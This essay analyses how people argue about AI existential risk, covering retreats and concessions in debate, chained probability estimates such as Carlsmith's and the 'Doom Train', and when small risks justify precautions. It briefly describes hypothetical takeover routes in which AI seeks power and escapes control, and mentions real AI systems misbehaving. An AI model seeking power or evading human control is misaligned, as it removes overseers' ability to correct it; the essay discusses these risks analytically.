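Some evasions leave the speaker's claim unchanged. Suber (1987), in *Logical rudeness*, uses that term for responses that spare a speaker from having to address a criticism. LessWrong's *Logical rudeness*, a wiki entry on the term, lists two of his main types: applying a theory of error or insanity to critics, and treating their criticism as behaviour to explain instead of an argument to answer. Someone who responds to every argument about AI risk by saying that its supporters belong to a doomsday cult is being rude in this sense, but she has not retreated, because she has not changed her claim. Suber adds that rudeness does not make a view false, and that refusing to answer people because they are rude is itself rude.

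Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, broadened the term in a blog post, also called *Logical Rudeness*, to cover several ways of shifting ground. One is to weaken a claim without admitting it. He describes people who first argue that the work of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making AI safe, is unnecessary or futile. When he presses them, they say it has a 10 per cent chance of being necessary, and that this is enough to justify funding it. Yudkowsky was concerned about the estimate rather than the funding. He thought 10 per cent was the wrong number, and they had stopped arguing about it.

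Yudkowsky also objects to switching back and forth between reasons. He reports a conversation with someone who claimed they would build human-level AI within five years and saw no need to work on safety, arguing that all AIs are automatically ethical. When Yudkowsky made headway against this, the person said instead that safety was clearly too hard, since the Singularity Institute had not solved it. When he attacked that argument, the person returned to the first one.

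Under Krabbe's rule, a speaker with two independent reasons may keep one after losing the other. The speaker here went wrong by bringing back the first reason as if nobody had answered it. These two reasons are also difficult to hold at the same time, because if all AIs are automatically ethical, making them ethical isn't hard.

Yudkowsky calls these moves outright fallacies only when the speaker equivocates between the strong claim and the weak one. He asks people who withdraw a claim to do it "as a visible concession". Commenters on the post disagreed about how hard to press for that. One had found that people forced to admit defeat fight back ferociously, while those allowed to leave with dignity sometimes change their minds later. Another thought that people who never feel defeated gradually return to their stronger position. These are only anecdotes, but they are a good reason to keep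 recording what people claim after the debate is over.

### Five questions and five verdicts

Together these accounts suggest five questions to ask, in this order, about a change of claim.

1. *Did the speaker assert the first claim?* If he only supposed or conceded it, he can drop it freely. If he asserted it, check whether he still stands by it. Someone who says "even if I'm wrong about the date" is granting the critic's point without accepting it.
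2. *Did the first wording allow the new claim?* This depends on the question he was answering and the conclusion he drew. "AI can't do that" may well have meant "today's AI can't", but not if he used it to argue that nobody need ever prepare.
3. *Did he acknowledge the change?* "Maybe not" is enough, and so is any other wording that makes it clear he no longer stands by the first claim.
4. *Did he drop the conclusions that depended on the first claim?* He may keep a conclusion if he has another reason for it, as Peter did when he turned to the weather reports.
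5. *Did the first claim come back?* Anyone may reopen a question with a new argument. Repeating the old claim to a new audience, with nothing added, is different.

The answers lead to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | What the record shows | What the speaker still has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | He made clear that he no longer stood by the first claim. | The new claim, and any conclusion he keeps |
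| Clarification | His first words, in context, already allowed the new reading. | The claim on that reading |
| Concession for argument's sake | He granted the critic's point without asserting it, and did not give up the first claim. | The first claim and the fallback |
| Retreat | He weakened or switched his claim under criticism without saying that he had given up the first one. | The new claim, and the first one until he retracts it |
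| Undetermined | The words are missing, or they fit more than one verdict. | Whatever the surviving words commit him to |

A correction can still leave the argument unsound. Someone who says "I was wrong to say never" but still argues that nobody should ever prepare has corrected a premise and kept a conclusion that depended on it. A silent change does less harm if the speaker also drops the conclusion, but it is still a retreat if he made it under criticism, because listeners who missed the change will still believe that he stands by "never".

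Hague's answer can't be classified until somebody checks what he said in 2004. Duncan's case is awkward because he changed his position before Sopel challenged him, then denied the change when criticized. It would be fair to record this as an unacknowledged change, but not as a retreat.

### The radio debate again

The invented commentator first said that machines would never match people, then fell back on "not for decades". This was a retreat, because "never" cannot mean "not for decades" and he did not acknowledge the change. He might have quietly changed his mind, or he might still have believed "never" and chosen to defend only part of it. He owed the critic a retraction in the first case and a defence of "never" in the second, but he gave neither.

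His next two answers, "If they do, they will do as they're told" and "If not, we can switch them off", were concessions for argument's sake. Each time, the critic had asked him to suppose something he had denied, and he supposed it without accepting it. He had not abandoned the date or the claim about obedience, so he still has to defend both, along with the claim about the off switch, though a hostile listener might count these answers as two more retreats. How likely such a series of fallbacks is to hold is a separate question.

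The commentator retreated again when he said "I only say present harms come first". The word "only" makes this sound like a clarification, much as Duncan presented his policy as unchanged, but the commentator's earlier statements about machines can't be read as a claim about priorities.

He could fairly reply that "only" referred to his practical advice, since the critic had just asked whether he would ignore the whole subject. On that reading, if he had earlier told listeners that the subject deserved no attention, he has still weakened his advice without saying so. But if he never gave that advice explicitly and the person keeping the record inferred it from "never", the verdict should be undetermined.

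A week later he went back to his first conclusion, "science fiction and nothing to worry about", without offering a new argument for it, so this was a return. The two concessions are still not retreats, because he had never given up the claims behind them.

Small changes in wording would have changed the verdicts. If he had said, "I shouldn't have said never, but it won't be for decades", that would have been a correction, though he would then have needed another reason for ignoring the subject in the long run. If the critic had objected that ordinary users cannot switch off a data centre, and he had answered that by "we" he meant the people who run it, that would have been a clarification. If the only record of the debate were a newspaper's report that he had "softened his line on AI", the verdict would have to be undetermined, since the reporter might have been describing any of these.

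## Testing a chain of "even if" arguments

The invented radio commentator gave three defences in turn: machines will not match people for decades, even if they did they would obey, and even if they disobeyed people could switch them off. The catastrophe his critic has in mind happens only if all three defences fail, and several moderate doubts can together make that quite unlikely. Giving three defences therefore need not mean that he has no good argument, though listeners may think so because somebody with one good reason would hardly need two more.

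Suppose he puts numbers on them. He gives machines a 0.5 chance of matching people within thirty years. If they do, he thinks there is a 0.4 chance that they disobey, and if they disobey, a 0.3 chance that nobody can switch them off. The chance that all three defences fail is then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.

He can be 94 per cent confident that at least one defence will hold, although he isn't very confident of any of them. This is the *product rule*:

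P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule holds whether or not the events are independent, as long as every number after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of that event given that the earlier ones have happened. A speaker who says "even if" is committed to using these conditional probabilities. The 0.3 therefore has to be the chance of failing to switch off a machine that is as capable as a person and has already disobeyed, not the chance of failing to switch off today's chatbots. A commentator who defends the off switch by saying he can unplug his laptop has estimated a different probability.

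There is also a limit to how far stacking doubts can lower the overall probability. Six steps give 0.1 per cent only if their probabilities have a geometric average of about 0.32 (the sixth root of 0.001).

| Probability at each of six steps | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.32 | 0.1% |

If someone puts the overall risk at one in a thousand but accepts most of the individual steps whenever a critic raises them, they did not derive that estimate from the chain of arguments.

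The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argued for taking the risk seriously. He considered catastrophe by 2070 and gave each premise a probability conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation (65 per cent).
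2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
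6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent, the same as six steps of 0.61 each would give. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He wrote the report before ChatGPT existed, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much small changes to each step can alter the result of a long chain. Six steps of 0.68 each would give roughly double the total, and few people could say whether 0.61 or 0.68 better describes their own uncertainty.

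### Riding the Doom Train

Liron Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a July 2025 episode of his podcast Doom Debates, takes a guest through eleven claims that he calls the Doom Train. Each claim is a stop where a passenger can get off before the train reaches doom. The guest was Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, who in June had published his own probabilities for the stops and an overall estimate of 2.76 per cent. A year later Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, went through the list again. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.)

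| Claim | Chance that it is true, June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| The development process is safe | 20% | 30% |
| Capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | counted with the one above | counted with the one above |
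| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| Aligning a superintelligence is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% |
| Once people solve that problem, there will be peace | 80% | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% | 1% |
| "AI doomerism" is bad epistemology | no number | no number |

He used "AGI" to mean a system that beats people at all significant cognitive tasks, and "soon" to mean by 2040. He also reworded the claim about safe development to say that if a misaligned AGI emerges, people will identify and stop it in time.

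Robins says that anyone who doesn't believe in doom must agree with at least one of the claims on the list. That is true of someone who is certain there will be no doom, but not of someone who merely thinks doom is unlikely. A person who gives each of five necessary steps a 60 per cent chance thinks every step is more likely than not, and so would agree with none of the claims, yet should give the conclusion only about an 8 per cent chance. A critic who demands that this person choose a claim is asking for a commitment that the position doesn't require.

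Robins did not simply multiply his way down the list. If he had treated every claim as a defence that must fail before doom can happen, he would have got 3.7 per cent. His flowchart gave 30.6 per cent, because it contains two routes to doom. On the takeover route, AI goes far beyond human intelligence by 2040, is a physical threat, isn't moral, tries to conquer the universe, resists alignment, escapes control and spares nobody:

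0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.185.

The other route covers the futures in which a superintelligence exists but is harmless, moral, unambitious or aligned. These have a combined probability of about 0.61, and in a fifth of them there is no peace, which adds about 0.12. The two routes total roughly 0.306, and the same tree reproduces his later totals.

About 40 per cent of his first total therefore depended on the claim about peace, and he told Shapira that his 80 per cent estimate for it was "based on vibes". In the original article he had described that figure as the chance of a utopian future. The remaining 20 per cent therefore probably includes many futures that fall well short of utopia but aren't doom, and his tree counts these as catastrophes.

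Robins reduced his estimate from 30.6 to 2.76 per cent by applying three further discounts, which he called Bayes factors. He multiplied by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) thought that humanity would be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed to think so too. A Bayes factor compares how probable some evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Robins multiplied the probability by these factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, as Shapira pointed out on the programme. A probability of 30.6 per cent means odds of 0.44 to 1, and multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.04 to 1, or about 3.8 per cent. The error lowered his result by only one percentage point, but it would have been serious if he had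 started higher. For example, starting from 90 per cent, his method gives 8 per cent, while the correct one gives 45.

Shapira's more damaging objection was to the choice of factors. Anyone can think of more, he said, such as the Earth's record of mass extinctions, which would push the number back up. He also argued that humanity's survival so far is not evidence, because people in a world due to end in 2027 would have seen the same history up to then. Robins accepted that he should not have called it a Bayes factor, though he still wanted to count it somewhere. He next weakened the factor for developers and officials, after Shapira read out former national security officials' endorsements of a book predicting extinction. By the end of the episode, Robins had weakened the three factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 and arrived at 8 per cent.

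His starting point had also changed before the debate. He had originally divided "AI won't try to conquer the universe" into three possibilities: AI has no goals of its own (2 per cent), it is aligned by default (40 per cent), or it has bad but modest goals (8 per cent). He treated these as mutually exclusive, so he could add them up. He then read a paper by Anthropic on misbehaviour in AI agents and cut alignment by default to 15 per cent, which halved the probability of the whole claim from 50 to 25 per cent. That raised his tree's total to 37.5 per cent and his discounted figure to 3.38 per cent.

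Most of the increase to 17.42 per cent came from smaller discounts. Robins also changed his views on AI. He became more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040, after a year of better AI agents and breakthroughs in mathematics. He became less confident that intelligence makes machines good, partly because AI systems had done things that they admitted were wrong. He became more optimistic about stopping a misaligned AGI, because companies and governments had reacted to high-profile incidents that fell short of catastrophe. Together, these changes raised the tree's total only from 37.5 to 42.2 per cent, which would have given a final figure of 3.8 per cent with the old discounts.

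But he had decided that the discounts were "completely wrong". He dropped the argument from failed prophecies, because most earlier prophets of doom had no expertise in what they warned about, and because nobody could have been around to observe an earlier extinction. He called his trust in the silence of officials politically naive, and noted that AI companies and governments had in any case become much more vocal. That left the superforecasters, whose median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88 per cent. He gave them 60 per cent of the weight and himself the other 40:

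0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 ≈ 17.42.

The two decimal places in his title suggest more precision than his estimate has. He admits that the 60 per cent weight on the superforecasters is largely arbitrary, and so is the kind of average. With a weight of 80 per cent the answer would be 9 per cent, and with 40 per cent it would be nearly 26 per cent. If he had kept 60 per cent but averaged the logarithms of the odds, it would be about 5 per cent. The two estimates also don't concern quite the same event. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, whereas doom in the broader sense he discusses could include a permanent dictatorship in which everybody survives.

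Robins thought even 2.76 per cent high enough to justify work on safety, and he published his reasons and said openly which of them he had given up, so it would be unfair to treat this as a dismissal that collapsed. But his revisions do show that the long list of claims settled much less than it seemed to. Judgements about whom to trust, which were not on the list, first reduced his estimate by a factor of eleven and then raised it again.

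### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the error that can arise in these calculations the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him even odds at each stage and arrived at about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk, quotes three of Yudkowsky's complaints in order to answer them. Yudkowsky says that people multiply unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones, and that they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. He also says that they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can drive the probability of anything towards zero.

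An example shows how much the failure to condition can matter. Imagine a sceptic who is 80 per cent sure that AI progress is about to stall. If it stalls, he gives each of three steps towards catastrophe a 0.1 chance, and if it doesn't, he gives each of them 0.9. When somebody asks him about any one of the steps by itself, he should say 0.26, because

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

Multiplying 0.26 by itself three times gives 1.8 per cent. But if the first step happens, he has learned that progress probably did not stall, and should now give the second step 0.65. If that happens too, the third should get 0.86. The correct answer is

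0.26 × 0.65 × 0.86 ≈ 0.15,

which is about eight times as high. He made no mistake about any single step. He only forgot that the first surprise ought to change his mind about the rest. Yudkowsky thinks this is hard to get right even for people who know the rule, because imagining that a surprising thing has happened moves them less than seeing it happen would.

The same thing may have affected the Doom Train. Shapira warned that he had not separated the stops precisely enough for their probabilities to be multiplied as independent events. Conditional probabilities can also be multiplied, and some of Robins's numbers were explicitly conditional. But two of his claims, that intelligence yields moral goodness and that AI is aligned by default, both describe ways a machine could turn out well without much effort from anyone, so evidence against one is usually some evidence against the other.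 In June 2025 Robins cut his probability for alignment by default from 40 to 15 per cent and left moral goodness at 30. A year later he lowered moral goodness to 15, again partly because AI systems had misbehaved.

Yudkowsky's complaint about other routes applies to many dismissals because they respond to the scenario of a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. The commentator's off switch offers some protection against a single disobedient machine, but it may not help against a slow breakdown to which thousands of obedient systems contribute, so his 6 per cent covers only one route. If he gave the slow route an independent 4 per cent chance, his total would be almost 10 per cent. A tree, unlike a chain,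 can include several routes. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents such a tree, produced for the 2026 AI Safety Camp. Users set their own probability for each threat and can see how much changing an assumption affects the total.

Kaufman had a personal reason to reply, because Yudkowsky had called his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answers that he used conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote. He left out other routes to revival because he thought the most obvious one, reviving the frozen body itself, had less than a 0.1 per cent chance. He also denies being a motivated sceptic who added stages until the number was small enough. He wanted cryonics to work, and he had fixed the probability at which he would sign up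 before building the model.

He concedes that his first version contained so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, and that imagining a string of successes is difficult enough to be a reason to trust such models less. But he still thinks breaking a problem into steps is better than guessing at the whole, because it makes people think the steps through. Businesses routinely do this when they estimate how many website visitors will buy something.

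I think Kaufman is right about the method, but the comparison with websites gives little support to forecasts about AI. A shop can count how many of last month's visitors reached each page, but forecasters have no comparable data on whether superintelligences obey. They have to guess the probability at each step, so using six estimates instead of one helps only if the six are easier to make.

A simple check is to estimate the total probability in more than one way. Kaufman's example is somebody who puts the chance of war at 50 per cent, and also gives 50 per cent each to war with Russia and war with China. Those numbers are inconsistent unless the person expects any war to be with both at once. Likewise, a commentator who reaches 6 per cent by listing what must go wrong could also list the different ways catastrophe could happen. If that gives him 30 per cent, he doesn't yet have an estimate.

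### Kettles and pleadings

All this assumes that the defences are conditional. In *The Interpretation of Dreams*, Sigmund Freud describes a man whose neighbour accuses him of damaging a borrowed kettle. The man says that he returned it undamaged, that it already had a hole when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it at all. Freud remarks that the man will be acquitted if people accept just one of these defences.

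That is partly right. The neighbour's complaint succeeds only if the man borrowed the kettle, it was sound at the time, and it came back damaged. A stranger with no knowledge of the affair could reasonably doubt all three and multiply their probabilities. But the man knows whether he borrowed the kettle, and he has given three accounts of his own behaviour that cannot all be true. The contradiction gives people a reason to disbelieve whatever he says about the kettle, so the accounts weaken his defence instead of adding to each other.

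His lawyer could raise the same defences without contradiction: "My client denies borrowing the kettle. If he did borrow it, it already had a hole. And if it was sound, he returned it sound." Lawyers call this *pleading in the alternative*, and the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a party state as many separate defences as it has, "regardless of consistency". The rule makes sense because lawyers have to file pleadings before the court hears the evidence, and because a pleading isn't testimony, where the man himself could not swear to all three stories.

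People arguing about AI in public sometimes prepare for several possibilities, as a lawyer does, which is reasonable because nobody knows yet what future machines will be like. At other times they are saying what they believe. A columnist does this when she writes in her own voice that AI is only glorified autocomplete, and a month later that it will cure cancer. If she uses both claims to argue against regulation, she owes her readers an explanation of how both can be true.

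She might repair the argument by putting "if" in front of each claim. If AI is only autocomplete, rules to prevent catastrophe are pointless, and if it can cure cancer, rules would delay the cure. The claims no longer contradict each other, but each still has to support her conclusion on its own. The second has a problem, because a machine that could invent a cure might also be able to invent a disease.

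When a speaker leaves out the word "if" and it's unclear which kind of defence they are offering, asking for percentages can help. The probabilities of two claims that exclude each other cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Someone can coherently be 40 per cent confident that AI will stay feeble and 40 per cent confident that it will be powerful and kind, but they cannot coherently be 90 per cent confident of each.

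### Miss Scarlett's defence

A speaker can also keep different answers ready for different critics. *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, a mathematical logic paper by Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), examines whether this is fair. It builds on an approach that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung began in 1995, which represents a debate as a diagram. Each point is an argument, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first argument attacks the second. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another.

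The usual standard, admissibility, requires a defender to have one conflict-free set of arguments that counterattacks every attacker. Andrews and colleagues think this can be too strict, because the attackers may contradict each other. The defender then has to answer everything within one account, while the opponent can switch between incompatible objections without committing to any of them. They call this unfairness "Master versus Ignoramus". Their alternative is *tenability*. In its simplest form, a position is tenable if the defender can answer every conflict-free attack by extending the position into a conflict-free set, which may be different for each attack.

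They illustrate this with characters from the board game Cluedo. Miss Scarlett says that she was not at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says that he saw her leaving by the west exit at the time, and Mr Green says that he saw her leaving by the east exit. She has two helpful witnesses. According to Mrs White, Mustard and Professor Plum were with her in the lounge all evening, so Mustard can't have seen anything. According to Plum, Green and Mrs White were with him in the study all evening, so Green can't have either. (The paper puts the crime in the ballroom but the exits in the library. The story works only if these are the same place, since otherwise both sightings would give her an alibi.)

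Her two witnesses cannot both be telling the truth, because they put themselves in different rooms. So no single account answers both accusers, and her claim fails by the standard of admissibility. But Mustard and Green cannot both be right either. She can call Mrs White if the prosecutor relies on Mustard, and Plum if he relies on Green. Her claim is tenable because she can answer any accusation the prosecutor can consistently make.

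Andrews and colleagues contrast this with a case in which the accusers contradict each other but the defendant has no witnesses of her own. Her position is then untenable, because to rebut Mustard she would have to rely on Green, who also puts her at the scene. People who dismiss AI risk sometimes make this mistake when they point out that one critic expects disaster in three years and another in thirty. The critics can't both be right about the date, but one being wrong doesn't refute the other.

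A tenable position also need not be true. Only one of Miss Scarlett's witnesses can be honest, and which one it is doesn't depend on whom the prosecutor calls. She might win either version of the trial even though she is guilty. Tenability means that a speaker can keep arguing, but it doesn't measure how probable the claims are.

The simple form covers only one exchange. In the stronger form, the two sides take turns, and both may add to what they have said but never take anything back. Andrews and colleagues give an example in which the defender has two possible replies to an opening objection. She survives the first round with either one but loses the second, because the opponent has a further objection that she can't answer without contradicting her reply. They add that the rules of the stronger form don't require the opponent to defend his own objections, and that a reasonable defender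 might refuse to keep answering someone who never does.

### Too clever and too limited

Dismissals of AI risk often claim both that AI will be clever enough to understand us and that it will be too limited to do harm. These claims seem to contradict each other. Suppose a speaker uses them to answer two critics.

The first critic fears that a machine too stupid to grasp what people mean will carry out a badly worded order, with disastrous results. The speaker replies that such a machine will be too limited to do much harm. The second critic fears a brilliant machine that nobody could stop. The speaker replies that this machine will be clever enough to understand what people want from it.

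If a machine has to be either dim or brilliant, an objection about a dim machine and an objection about a brilliant one can't both apply, so the speaker is entitled to answer them separately. In each reply, he accepts the critic's description of the machine and says what would follow from it, so both replies can be true. Quoting the replies side by side without the objections they answered would make a coherent position look self-contradictory.

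He would lose this advantage if he dropped the conditions. Suppose he tells the first critic outright that AI *will* be clever enough to understand us. She can point out that a machine that understands people well can also manipulate them, and he can no longer say that it will be too limited. If he instead tells her that it will be too limited to do harm, she can ask why anybody should trust such a limited machine to run a power station, where a machine doesn't need to be clever to kill people by mistake. These are the second-round defeats that Andrews and colleagues describe.

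A harder problem is that the objections may not exclude each other. One machine could be superb at breaking into computers and designing viruses but poor at working out what people want. A critic who describes such a machine can consistently raise both objections. Neither reply works against her, because the machine is capable enough to do harm but not clever enough to understand us. The speaker can't rule it out by saying that intelligence is a single quantity if he also agrees with Steven Pinker that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Pinker's view is a respectable reason to doubt that AI will become all-powerful, but it also implies that machines with such uneven abilities are more likely.

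The critic could also grant that the machine understands people perfectly but deny that it cares. When Shapira and Robins discussed the claim that intelligence yields moral goodness, Shapira objected that some psychopaths are cleverer than nearly everybody else and don't one day realise that they were wrong. To answer this objection, the speaker would have to address what the machine wants, and neither of the speaker's claims does that.

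Some made-up numbers show how much a missing case can matter. Say there is a 60 per cent chance that the most powerful machines are dim, 30 per cent that they are brilliant all round, and 10 per cent that they are lopsided. The speaker's replies are good ones, so the chance of catastrophe is only 1 per cent with dim machines and 10 per cent with brilliant ones. With lopsided machines, for which he has no reply, it is 50 per cent. The total is

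0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.086.

More than half of that comes from the one case he never discussed, although he would have called it the least likely of the three.

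## Checking what conclusion the weaker claim supports

If the radio commentator's arithmetic is right and his three defences leave only a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, he can fairly say that he expects things to go well. But he began by telling listeners that the subject deserved no attention, and it is far from obvious that a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe deserves none. People often weaken a premise but keep the conclusion they drew from it, and the change is easy to miss because the conclusion stays the same.

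There is a simple test for it:

1. Write down the action that the speaker recommends.
2. Put the weaker claim in place of the stronger one.
3. Ask whether the recommendation still follows and, if it doesn't, what extra premise it needs.

For instance, "never" would be a reason not to prepare, but "not before 2050" is one only if the speaker adds another claim, such as that preparing takes five years and starting early achieves nothing. He may believe that, and he may be right, but it is a claim about preparation, and his reasons for the date don't support it. If he presents those reasons as reasons for doing nothing, he is arguing "motte, therefore bailey", treating the weaker claim as if it supported the same conclusion as the stronger one.

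Sometimes the recommendation still holds under the weaker claim because it never depended on the danger being small. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* quotes the US senator Ted Cruz, who called Jacob Coxon's warning "scary as hell" but a pause "an impossible endeavor", because China would not pause. Cruz can consistently oppose a pause however frightened he is. His argument depends on other premises, such as that China would refuse any deal, and it applies only to pausing, so it gives no reason to spend less on safety research.

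### The price of a precaution

Whether a small risk justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs and how much good it would do. Imagine one that costs 1 unit (a billion dollars, say) and would avert an expected loss of 50 units if catastrophe were otherwise certain. The 50 already allows for failure. For instance, the catastrophe might cost 1,000 units, and the precaution might have a one in twenty chance of preventing it. If p is the chance of catastrophe without the precaution, it is worth paying for when

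p × 50 > 1,

that is, when p is above 2 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss averted | Gain after paying 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% ("practically impossible") | 0.005 | −0.995 |
| 1% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 |
| 4% | 2 | 1 |
| 6% (the commentator's figure) | 3 | 2 |

"Practically impossible" therefore supports doing nothing. "Probably under 5 per cent" doesn't settle the question, since 1 per cent and 4 per cent are both under 5 and give opposite answers. The word "probably" makes a difference too. Say the speaker is 80 per cent sure that the right figure is about 1 per cent, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is about 10. His overall probability is

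0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

so he ought to pay, although he thinks the right figure is most likely below the threshold.

The threshold applies to only one precaution. Another precaution that did the same good but cost 10 units would be worth taking only above 20 per cent, so the commentator could consistently support the cheaper one and oppose the more expensive one. "Don't pause AI" and "don't bother with AI safety" are very different recommendations, and a claim that supports one may give no support to the other.

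Actual estimates of the danger are often well above 2 per cent. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median respondent gave human extinction or a similarly bad outcome a 5 to 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording of the question. But the 2 per cent threshold is invented, and setting a realistic one requires actual cost figures. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* approaches that problem using the example of airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of every new American car to make a death less likely. It draws on two papers by the economist Chad Jones and concludes that society should spend a lot more on AI safety than it does. Jones wrote both papers before he went to work at Anthropic.

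### Four replies

A dismisser who accepts the arithmetic can still dispute its inputs, for example by arguing that the precaution costs more than its supporters admit. If it cost 5 units, the threshold would rise from 2 to 10 per cent, and the commentator's 6 per cent would then support doing nothing.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes this case against a pause. The post, on the forum LessWrong, attributes AI progress to cheaper computing and rising investment, and says that investment depends on momentum. Once a pause broke the momentum, restarting would be hard, so a pause probably means an "AI winter". Wolajacy considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. If so, even a modest chance of never restarting adds a lot to the bill. Say that losing superintelligence for good would cost 100 units, and that a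 pause with a direct cost of 1 unit has a 5 per cent chance of causing that loss. The expected cost is then 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units, and the threshold rises to 12 per cent.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to last extremely long. She compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. If the chance of a permanent stop is only 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 1.1 units and the threshold is 2.2 per cent. The two of them could agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about pausing. The history of industries that governments shut down and later wanted back, such as nuclear power in some countries, would help more here than another estimate of extinction risk.

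Even if this reply is a strong argument against a pause, it may not apply to less disruptive measures. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a policy group, Fist and Khan accept that slowing AI could delay cures for diseases and other large benefits. They still recommend "low-regret" steps, meaning preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Someone who objects only to the harm a pause would do has given no reason to reject these steps.

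Another reply is that *the precaution would not work*. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading AI companies paused on their own, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would take bigger risks. A precaution that makes catastrophe more likely isn't worth taking, however small the sacrifice, and the higher the initial danger, the more harm it could do. This is a serious objection to a pause by one company or one country. It is weaker against a pause by all the leading developers, but then someone has to show that they would join and that others could check whether they had paused.

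Decker also says that there is no realistic path to AI killing everybody for at least three years. That is about as strong a claim as one needs to argue against stopping everything this month. It would be a poor reason to put off work that takes five years, but he doesn't use it that way. He accepts that AI could kill everyone, and he says companies can reduce the risk by spending more on monitoring and delaying when a risky situation comes up.

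A third reply is that *tiny probabilities of vast losses should not govern policy*. Richards and colleagues' comparison with Pascal's wager concerned infinite losses, but finite losses can raise the same problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 100 billion units is an expected loss of 100 units, so by that arithmetic it would be worth giving up 1 unit to remove a threat that almost certainly doesn't exist. It is reasonable not to follow the arithmetic that far, even if nobody has a perfect rule for where to stop.

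But the reply works only if the probability is tiny, and neither 6 per cent nor "probably under 5 per cent" is tiny. A speaker who has retreated to one of those figures can't use the reply without returning to the claim he stopped defending, which was something like "practically impossible".

*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, another LessWrong post, sets out several rules of thumb that might justify such a low figure. The amount people consume has tended to grow for 12,000 years, and extinction would break the trend. Clever theories often fail in unforeseen ways. Bad ideas spread further when they make good science fiction, so the ideas that reach us are worse on average if they resemble science fiction. People who warn of doom may gain status or donations if others believe them.

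The post calls this case extremely strong but finds the arguments for the risk as strong or stronger, and notes that its model of the trend makes no predictions for 2047 or later. One commenter adds that a graph of things made on purpose could keep rising after machines had replaced people. Others say that such rules help in deciding whether a subject is worth examining, but that after examining it, one should rely mostly on the arguments themselves. Lowering someone's estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent takes evidence that is about 1,100 times as probable if AI is safe as if it is not. A general suspicion of clever arguments might justify a factor of five or ten, but it is hard to see how it could justify a factor of a thousand.

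The last reply is that attention is limited, so a precaution takes time and money that people would have used for something else. This is plainly true, but how much it counts against the precaution depends on what would be displaced. Critics of AI risk usually say it would be work on the harms AI is doing now.

### Distraction, human frailty and checkpoints

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues write out that complaint as the *Distraction Argument*, with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

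- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. It follows that the talk does distract from them.

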